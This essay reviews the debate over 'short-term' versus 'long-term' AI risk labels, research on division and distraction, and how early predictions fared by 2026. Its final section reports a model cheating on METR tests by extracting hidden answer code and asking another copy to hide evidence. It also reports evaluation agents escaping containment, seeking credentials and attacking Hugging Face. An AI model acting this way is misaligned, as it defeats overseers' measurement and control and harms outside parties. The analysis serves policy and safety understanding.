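That description of AI Now's work is fair, but it fits inequality less well than the other three subjects. Prunkl and Whittlestone themselves asked whether injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. If so, AI Now was working on a problem that was labeled near-term but had long-term impacts, and a funder who cared only about the distant future might have overlooked it.

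### The Malicious Use report of 2018

The second test comes from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which considered only technologies that already existed, at least as demonstrations, or were plausible within five years. Yet many of the people behind it had a reputation for worrying about the far future. Seven of its 26 authors were from the Future of Humanity Institute, and others came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and from OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute helped to pay for the work. The lead author, Miles Brundage, had defined long-term issues by capability a year earlier.

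"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) gave several reasons for looking only about five years ahead. It aimed to describe the attacks people were likely to see soon if nobody built better defences. It said researchers had paid more attention to unintended harms, such as biased algorithms, than to deliberate ones. It also called the consequences of human-level AI "difficult to conceptualize", although it cited a survey in which most AI researchers thought such AI was more likely than not within fifty years. These are good reasons for a short horizon, but they don't explain why it should be five years rather than three or ten.

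The paper's account of email fraud shows why there was reason to worry about even the next five years. In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends the same false message to a huge number of people. In spear phishing, the criminal researches each victim and writes a personal message, which works much better but takes much longer. If a generic message fools one person in 10,000 and a personal one fools one in 20, a criminal can get one victim a day by sending either 10,000 generic messages or 20 personal ones. If software can do the research and writing, the same criminal can send 10,000 personal messages a day and get 500 victims.

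Brundage and colleagues also used "medium-term", which they defined by both dates and capabilities. Their medium term begins at least five years ahead, once criminals widely use AI and defenders have responded. It ends when AI no longer needs any human input to attack or defend.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) left out some threats that were not distant. It excluded mass unemployment and careless racing between AI developers because it covered only deliberate attacks, but it called such threats "real, important, and urgent."

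"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) focuses on the next five years, but its conclusion looks further ahead. It warns that very capable systems might one day have a "just add your own goals" property, so that someone with little expertise could direct one at a harmful aim, and it calls for preparation to begin immediately. The institutes behind the report were still interested in advanced AI, but they had chosen a subject for which a five-year horizon was useful. This suggests that "long-term" is a poor label for an organisation as well as for a problem.

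### Where the dimensions come apart

The same report gives an example of extreme harm from fairly ordinary technology, which doesn't require a machine as clever as a person. An army might run many autonomous weapons from one central server. An attacker who took over the server could turn them all at once on civilians or the army's own troops.

Brundage and colleagues expected governments and large companies to get the best defences first, which would make the most massive attacks the least likely, provided defences kept pace. An attack on a weapons server would therefore require only near-term capabilities, but it would be very extreme and uncertain. It would count as short-term if risks were sorted by capability, but would belong with long-term risks such as superintelligence if they were sorted by extremity.

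A harm can also be fairly certain and a long way off. Suppose a company leaks the genetic records of 10,000 newborns in 2018, and someone uses existing software to match the records to names. The children can't change their DNA, so the records will still identify them in 2078, when an insurer or an employer might misuse them. The loss of privacy is nearly certain, but much of the harm comes sixty years later.

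"Long-term" can be ambiguous even when it describes only impacts. Someone who worries about the survival of humanity might reasonably object that sixty years isn't long, and that an impact is long-term only if it lasts for centuries or more. Neither a leaked record nor an unfair mortgage decision seems likely to matter in the year 3000, which probably makes such examples less interesting to people who care most about the very distant future.

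### The case for the simple label

The labels "short-term" and "long-term" were still useful because they were brief and told a stranger roughly what a researcher worked on. A fuller description, such as "studies uncertain but extreme impacts of much more advanced systems," is too long to use when introducing a speaker.

The distinction also reflected a real difference in priorities. In an October 2016 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Baum described two groups of experts. One wanted action against superintelligent machines, even if they were decades or centuries away, because the catastrophe could be so large. The other considered this fear speculative and premature, and preferred to work on existing and near-future AI.

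Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that these differences were real, and thought the tension between extreme and well-understood problems might be the main cause of the split between the two groups. People who look for the largest possible harms usually have to accept some speculation, so the dimensions do tend to correlate. Prunkl and Whittlestone also had their own reason to want finer categories, because most of their research was on the more distant impacts of fairly near capabilities, which neither label describes. They asked people to be specific about what they meant by the two terms, but not to give them up.

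The label "long-term" worked well enough for some concerns. None of the five columns in the table lists privacy or autonomous weapons as long-term, and none lists self-improving systems as short-term. The label worked worst for reward hacking and value alignment, which have much the same cause in a robot vacuum cleaner as in a superintelligence. Anyone who called either of them "long-term" needed to say whether they meant the problem itself or only its worst form.

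## Did the division set researchers against each other or draw attention from present harms?

Critics have charged that labeling concerns as short-term or long-term splits researchers into hostile camps, and that talk of distant risks takes attention or money away from harm that AI already does. Either charge could be true without the other. Researchers could be hostile to each other even if both camps were well funded, and a department whose members got along could still spend its whole budget on superintelligence.

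### Baum's presentists and futurists

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) is the fullest early account of the camps. Baum called people who wanted attention to go to existing and near-term AI "presentists", and those who wanted it to go to radically transformative future AI "futurists". He drew on his reading and his own dealings with both groups, so this is an insider's description rather than a measurement.

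Baum traced the futurists to early researchers such as I. J. Good. He thought the presentists emerged when the first predictions of human-level AI failed and most researchers turned to narrow systems. By then, talk of human-level machines had become embarrassing. Baum quoted the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that his colleagues feared "losing our respectability".

Some futurists wanted to build a general AI because that had always been the field's dream. Others started from the ethical view that all lives count equally, including those of people not yet born. Baum saw an irony here, because the same principle motivates opposition to racial bias in criminal sentencing. A futurist could use it to set that bias aside by arguing that today's unfair sentences may make little difference to humanity's distant future, which presentists understandably found hard to accept.

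Baum proposed that the two groups realign according to whether they wanted AI to benefit society ("societalists") or pursued it for its own sake ("intellectualists"). Kate Crawford, who worried about discrimination, and Nick Bostrom, who worried about extinction, would then be on the same side. Societalists could work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, support technical research that helps with any AI system (Baum's example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*), and get more technical experts into government. Baum argued that if caring about society became normal among researchers, the norm would probably last until today's long-term problems became near-term.

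This is a sensible basis for cooperation, but societalists would still compete for resources. Suppose a foundation has one grant of $1 million and two societalists apply, one to audit sentencing software and the other to study how to shut down a very capable system. They agree that AI should benefit society, but only one of them can get the grant. Baum accepted that societalists would disagree about which effects to work on, and regarded this as normal politics.

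Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake. They argued that people who study distant risks should follow present-day work because policies and collaborations set up now could significantly change what happens later, and that people who work on privacy or bias could use the long-termists' forecasts and contingency plans. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) added a more direct connection, arguing that harm from existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. These are good reasons for the two groups to work together, but they don't show how far apart the groups were.

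### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 AI safety keywords, such as "corrigibility" and "reward hacking", and 102 AI ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45 percent of these papers matched only safety keywords, 46 percent matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent matched both.

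They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers. Of the ties between authors, 83.1 percent joined people on the same side. If the people who wrote only about safety and the people who wrote only about ethics had chosen co-authors at random from the two groups, the figure would have been about half.

The 83.1 percent figure is less dramatic than it looks, because 51 percent of the 4,564 authors had work that matched both lists. Roytburg and Miller also reported that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' ties stayed on their own side. All three percentages are consistent with 100 ties within safety for every 77 within ethics and 36 between the two, since 177 of those 213 ties, or 83.1 percent, are within one side. These counts include no third, mixed group, so the study seems either to have left researchers with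 mixed records out of this calculation or to have assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the 83.1 percent figure is a poor guide to the half of the core researchers who had worked on both subjects.

Two other results are more modest. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random. They also found that the best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two sides, which they took as a sign of fragility, but the figure was 86.4 percent with shuffled labels. Most of that concentration apparently comes from a few people who write papers with many others, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

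Specialists also tend to work with others in their own field, so a lack of co-authorship doesn't necessarily mean conflict. People in machine translation and computer vision presumably don't write many papers together either. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomised versions of itself, not with another pair of subfields, so it's hard to say whether the gap is unusually wide. They chose co-authorship over citation because citations are a noisy sign of influence, so a safety researcher who regularly read and cited fairness papers could still look isolated.

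What people said about each other is better evidence of hostility. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected reactions to a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety had published that year. Joanna Bryson called it "openly regulatory interference". The linguist Emily Bender had argued that people worried about extinction were "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harm, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres linked the preoccupation with extinction to eugenics. These prominent critics may be angrier than most researchers, but they are plainly objecting to more than a choice of specialism.

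### The complaint about distraction

The charge that the division drew attention from present harms was already well developed by October 2016, when Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote in Nature that fears about future AI "are distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". Calo knew the other side's work well, having commented on the 2015 research priorities.

One of their examples was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although they were at high risk. The hospital automatically put such patients in intensive care, so its records rarely listed them as needing further care, and the program learned from this that asthma was no cause for concern. Someone who studied only the software could easily miss the mistake, because it came from how the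 hospital treated these patients.

Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studies of this kind, which they called "social-systems analysis". Researchers would consider everyone a system affects, from its conception to its regulation, and whether anyone should build it at all.

They argued convincingly that researchers were neglecting these problems, but gave much less support for the claim that superintelligence was the reason. They listed three usual responses to worries about AI: following existing rules, designing systems around users' values, and thought experiments. Superintelligence appeared only under the third, alongside the question of whom a driverless car should hit. Baum's account suggests a more ordinary explanation. Computer scientists win grants and publications for intellectual merit, and often regard the social effects of their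 work as someone else's job. That would have held back social-systems analysis even if no one had been worried about superintelligence.

In her June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford complained that warnings about superintelligence had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". That was true, but the Future of Life Institute's first $7 million in grants was small compared with federal spending on AI research, and some of those grants paid for near-term work on weapons and liability. In those cases, worry about superintelligence helped raise money for present-day concerns.

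Others repeated the complaint, including the Asilomar signatory Dan Weld in 2017 and, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, the editors of *Nature* in 2023. A recent version comes from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they took long-term risks seriously but objected to how longtermists compare them with present harms. As Patrick Lin's example had shown, counting future people lets even a tiny chance of extinction outweigh any harm to people alive today. On many moral views, a benefit elsewhere can't cancel out a violation of someone's rights, so such violations may not belong in the calculation at all.

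This is a good objection to one method of setting priorities, but neither the home-insurance argument of 2015 nor the Asilomar principles depended on that method. Loi and colleagues also pointed out that longtermists may overlook slower routes to disaster. For example, violations of human rights might weaken a democracy, which might then fail to deal with a later threat.

### What the survey experiments found

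Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim of distraction on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

Each participant saw either five headlines with short introductions or none. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about the benefits of AI. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that writing quality would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

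The table shows how ratings changed after people read the existential-risk headlines.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | Up 0.28 (first) | Up 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | Up 0.18 (first) | Up 0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Down 0.42 (second), borderline | Up 0.11, not significant |
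| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Up 0.36 (second), not significant | Up 0.07, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi used a stricter standard for "significant" here than the usual 5 percent threshold because they tested 69 hypotheses, which they had registered in advance. If the headlines had made no difference to anything, about three of those tests would still have passed the usual threshold by luck.

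Only one result supports the critics, a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harm. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the threshold for significance, so it shouldn't be ignored. But in the larger third experiment, perceived impact rose slightly. That experiment had no British participants, so a small effect in Britain remains possible. In general, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

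The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about distraction over months of news coverage, since participants gave their ratings after a single short exposure. Participants could also rate every risk at 10, so they didn't have to choose between risks as a foundation does when it divides its budget. Someone might stay just as worried about biased software but now give their only donation to a group that works on extinction.

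Hoes made a cautious claim, telling the University of Zurich (2025) that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, went too far in treating the study as proof that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a fairer reading, that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

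There is also some evidence that talking about extinction is a poor way to capture public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. Several of these researchers work in campaigning, so they had a professional interest in the result, but their finding fits what Hoes and Gilardi found.

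### Money and legislation

On funding, Loi and colleagues cited $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. This figure shows what one side received but not what the other side lost, which depends on what the donor would have done otherwise. Baum observed that, for people who care most about the distant future, transformative AI competes with nuclear war and global warming rather than with near-term AI. If he is right, most of the money would not have gone to near-term work such as audits of sentencing software.

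Grants to groups that work on present harms haven't obviously declined either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and these groups might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

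Displacement is more plausible with public money and officials' time, because a government may have one budget for AI research and one team to write its AI rules. Loi and colleagues gave the example of a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that the funder had access to an influential office, but showing distraction would also require evidence of what the office dropped as a result.

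Governments differed in how much attention they gave present harms in late 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were about subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said that other international processes were better suited to present harms, which is a reasonable division of work if those processes do address them.

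Some critics blame talk of extinction for the hype and investment around AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the talk and the hype, since it made people excited about AI and also more afraid of it. A simple comparison of funding before and after the extinction statement therefore couldn't show whether the statement or ChatGPT caused any change.

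The division may also have drawn attention away from problems that fit neither label. Researchers argued in the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* that near-term work tends to react to scandals after they happen, while work on human-level AI is too abstract to guide decisions today. They wanted more research on the next five to 15 years, when people could foresee problems in some detail and still have time to prevent them. They didn't measure how little of this work existed, but they criticized the labels more directly than the complaint about superintelligence did.

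### Keeping the risk apart from its politics

In much of the quarrel, people confuse whether a risk is real with who benefits from talking about it. Sætra and Danaher wanted to separate these questions, and for the first they recommended the risk matrix, a chart companies use to sort dangers by likelihood and impact. As an illustration, they rated extinction from runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias as extremely high likelihood and lower impact. An organisation can then treat a risk, transfer it, stop the activity that causes it or tolerate it. A critic could therefore agree to put extinction on the chart and still argue that society should tolerate that risk for now and spend its money on bias.

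The distinction is useful because a speaker's motives don't change the probability of what he describes. Suppose the head of an AI company warns about extinction in the hope of delaying a law on biased hiring software. Critics would be right to expose his motive, but that wouldn't show that extinction is unlikely. Someone who is sure the danger is real could also admit that the company is exploiting it.

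A matrix can't settle the whole argument, though. Two people may agree on where bias and extinction belong in it and still disagree about which deserves more funding, because they differ on whether a very large harm to future people outweighs a certain injustice now. Sætra and Danaher also acknowledged that some critics regard the assessment itself as political, since someone has to decide which dangers to include. They doubted that people who associate "existential risk" with a sinister agenda would fill in a matrix.

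Those critics saw little chance of the kind of truce that Stix and Maas had proposed in *Bridging the gap*, in which both sides would support the same few policies, such as audits of algorithms or a ban on military uses of AI, without having to agree on the reasons. Something similar had already happened in 2016, when X and Bostrom recommended some of the same research to the White House for entirely different reasons.

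### Did the documents cause the division?

The division predates these documents. In 2009 the AAAI panel separated shorter-term challenges from fears of lost control, and Baum traced the presentists back decades further. He also cited a 2007 study of nanotechnology that found the same division between a mainstream that wanted attention and funding for existing work and a minority interested in transformative long-term possibilities. A new technology with a speculative future may therefore be enough to produce such a split, even without an open letter like the Future of Life Institute's.

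The documents could still have made the divide worse. Baum thought it had intensified after 2014 because of deep learning, Bostrom's book, celebrities' warnings and work by groups such as the Future of Life Institute. The money and conferences that annoyed Crawford presumably included the institute's. But a reader could have resented those without seeing the headings "short-term" and "long-term", and much of the 2015 document was about the problems Crawford wanted people to study.

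Of the early documents, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* best matches the present division, although it avoided sorting risks by when they might occur. It dealt with accidents and left fairness, privacy and policy to others, roughly as "safety" and "ethics" are divided today. Roytburg and Miller described its five problems as the agenda from which the main branches of safety research grew, and they drew their safety keywords from surveys organised around those problems. Amodei and colleagues can hardly have meant to divide researchers, since they had praised work on fairness. But they may have helped to define a field in which a researcher could spend a whole career on safety without reading about discrimination.

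To test this, someone would need to extend the co-authorship study back to about 2010. If ties between the two groups were common until 2015 and then fell sharply, the documents would be a plausible cause, especially if the fall was steepest among people who signed or cited them. If ties had always been rare, the documents probably recorded a division that already existed. Even then, the result might be unclear, because so few people published on AI safety before 2015 that a handful of papers could change the percentages. The most useful funding records would come from funders who considered both kinds of application, since these could show whether reviewers turned down work on present harms to pay for work on distant ones.

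## Which of the "long-term" problems have since appeared in working systems?

By late 2026, developers and outside testers had seen at least partial versions of several problems that the early documents tied to later, more capable AI. Nobody had seen an intelligence explosion or a superintelligence. Some changes that the AI100 panel had expected soon, such as everyday driverless cars, were taking longer than expected.

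| Item | How the early documents treated it | Record to late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | A small problem that would grow | Frequent enough in a leading model to spoil a measurement |
| Containing an AI system | Long-term | Agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company |
| Resistance to shutdown | Long-term | Only loosely related behaviour in the same incident |
| Scalable oversight | Open to experiment in 2016, but mainly important later | A daily need at a company with thousands of AI agents |
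| AI that improves AI | Long-term | AI leads about a quarter of one company's research, under supervision |
| Intelligence explosion | Long-term and speculative | Not observed |
| Superintelligence | Long-term and speculative | Not observed |
| Self-driving cars | Soon commonplace | In service in some cities, but still a small share of trips |

### Cheating on tests

Amodei and colleagues predicted in 2016 that reward hacking would matter more as agents became more capable. In June 2026, it interfered with an attempt by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure of capability is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take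 people from a few minutes to a whole day.

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

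A model's measured horizon depends heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four legitimately, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40 percent and the horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is above 20 hours. If the testers drop the three attempts that involved cheating, the rate is four out of seven, or 57 percent, but they have less data.

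This closely matches the 2016 description. The stated objective was to pass the task's checks, but the designers wanted a real solution, and the model exploited the difference. METR cautioned that prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but it had little reason to want the cheating exaggerated. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results in its own documentation for the model.

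The direct harm was small, but when a system cheats on a test, it is hard to tell whether it has reached a milestone on the way to general AI. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council had wanted officials to watch for these milestones.

METR also observed the model reasoning about how it was being evaluated, a possibility that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had mentioned only in passing. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

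METR found some of this reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches crude misbehaviour, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR would be more worried if detected misbehaviour fell sharply in a future model, since that could mean either that training had worked or that it had taught the model to hide. METR thought outsiders couldn't tell which from an ordinary test before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

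### Agents that got out of their test environment

OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents during a cybersecurity evaluation, but in July 2026 they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

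OpenAI was relying on a version of the "container" that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discussed in the long-term half of their 2015 document. However, the agents were much less capable than the machines discussed there, and their task in the evaluation was to find ways of breaking into software. OpenAI was also running them with reduced safeguards to see what they could do. An agent answering customers' emails would have been much less likely to do what these agents did.

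OpenAI named reward hacking as a primary driver of this containment failure and compared it to a boat-racing program from about a decade earlier, which kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. Researchers could study reward hacking in a simple game in 2016, and it later helped to produce a kind of failure that the 2015 document had classed as long-term. This supports that document's decision to use the same headings for its short-term and long-term halves.

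The incident also partly matches the prediction that capable systems would accumulate information and freedom of action whatever their goals. OpenAI reported that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and sought credentials and access that might help the group. The incident matches the prediction of resistance to shutdown much less closely. Bypassing a restriction is different from preventing an operator from switching the system off, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, after its security monitoring raised an alert.

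In 2016, the AI100 panel offered reassurance on the grounds that no machines had "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent". That condition was too narrow, because these agents had ordinary test assignments and still did something seriously harmful.

METR's account is useful because it doesn't rely only on OpenAI's conclusions. But the three investigators had only six days on site, OpenAI defined the period they could examine, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last one people get, though the incident itself isn't enough to tell whether that is right.

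### AI that does AI research

The 2015 document's most distinctive long-term problem concerned systems that improve themselves. The closest equivalent in 2026 is AI that helps to build its successors. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by its Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI "leads": it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

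Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. It didn't reach AL5 in any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A consistent bias in the ratings would affect the August figure more than the growth since February, so Claude's share has probably grown even if the 26 percent figure is wrong.

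The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, so the same value is compatible with a modest speedup or nearly a doubling. For example, assuming each percentage point of work takes the same amount of time, if Claude did its 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, research would take 74 percent as long and go about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also made people 1.5 times as fast on the 64 percent where it collaborates, research would take about 53 percent as long and go 1.9 times as fast.

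Anthropic's own judgement was relatively modest. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a published account of the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic said the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and didn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

Outsiders have good reason to want more than Anthropic's word. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on this kind of risk and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI did all of it. METR was criticizing the earlier report, but its last objection applies to any reassurance that depends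 on full automation being some way off.

The 2015 prediction has partly come true, though not in the form it emphasised. Its concern was with proofs that a successor was safe. People and other software test what Claude produces, much as IDSIA had proposed, rather than requiring such proofs from it.

### More work than people can check

Anthropic now faces the problem that Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight, with about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform.

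According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action these agents take before it goes ahead. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system scans transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which only about 50 reach a person. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see roughly one in a million or fewer.

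Working AI systems now clearly need scalable oversight. The monitoring figures include only what the monitors caught, so they can't show whether Anthropic has met that need. In one July week, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power for safety. The Asilomar principles called for planning "commensurate" with the importance of advanced AI, and it is hard to say whether 6 percent qualifies.

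### No explosion and no superintelligence

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI makes research much more efficient but people still direct it, or AI takes over its own improvement completely. Anthropic placed itself in the second. Human review of code had already become a bottleneck at the company, so writing code faster wouldn't by itself produce runaway growth.

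The absence of an intelligence explosion so far is not strong evidence that none is coming. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The available evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up its own development. One benchmark it cites tests whether models can reproduce the results of published research. Their success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, but repeating an experiment is much easier than choosing a good one.

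Superintelligence hadn't arrived either. A model doesn't qualify if it can't replace the researchers who build it, however good it is at coding. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, and thought that current models' limited capability was still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control.

The word "superintelligence" has become less useful. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so in federal reports it also covers ordinary AI, such as a program that sorts parcels. The order also called for a draft definition within 60 days, but only Congress can change the statute.

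### Cars, robots and jobs

The AI100 panel expected self-driving cars to become commonplace soon and to change where people live by 2030. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, now carries paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. But nearly all car trips in America still have a human driver. The panel was right that the technology would work but too optimistic about how quickly it would spread, although four years remain until 2030.

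It did better on home robots, perhaps because it expected so little. The typical household robot is still a vacuum cleaner.

The panel expected machines to take over tasks more often than whole occupations. One of its members, Erik Brynjolfsson, later co-wrote *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026), which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The lack of widespread displacement fits the panel's forecast fairly well. But the panel had singled out taxi and truck drivers as the people who might lose their jobs altogether, not young people at the start of their careers.

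### "Very unlikely" by 2036

The White House said in 2016 that broad human-level machine intelligence was very unlikely within 20 years. Ten years later, forecasters disagree about whether it will arrive in the ten that remain.

On 26 July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 users of the prediction website Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. If half the probability falls before that date, the chance of such a system by 2036 is above 50 percent, which contradicts the White House.

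The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was much more cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put the chance of general AI before 2100 at 80 percent and, if it does arrive by then, gave 2050 as the middle date. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), or about 17 percent by 2036 if that chance is spread evenly over the 24 years from 2026. General AI by 2036 could fairly be called "unlikely" on those figures, but "very unlikely" is a stretch.

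Part of the gap comes from the institute's strict definition, which required its panel to imagine AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The White House could still be right, but in 2026 its forecast is a poor basis for policy.

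### The accord of September 2026

In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council advised that long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on the same day he signed the naming order.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees everything. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

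In 2016, the research plan treated value alignment as a long-term research subject. Ten years later, the president signed a document asking companies to start monitoring alignment immediately.

The Council relied on companies to report their progress voluntarily, and the accord is voluntary too. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could both pass their audits with very different tests, and nobody would know which model was safer. The text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Arnold & Porter thought that voluntary commitments like these could, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. That could give the accord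 some force in court without a new law.

The accord is a good test of the Council's claim that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Earlier that month, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for government regulation and a broader slowdown in AI. Trump had dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Both then signed the accord, so people who disagree completely about the danger can still agree on audits. They couldn't agree on regulation or how fast companies should go, where the right policy depends heavily on whether the fears are justified.
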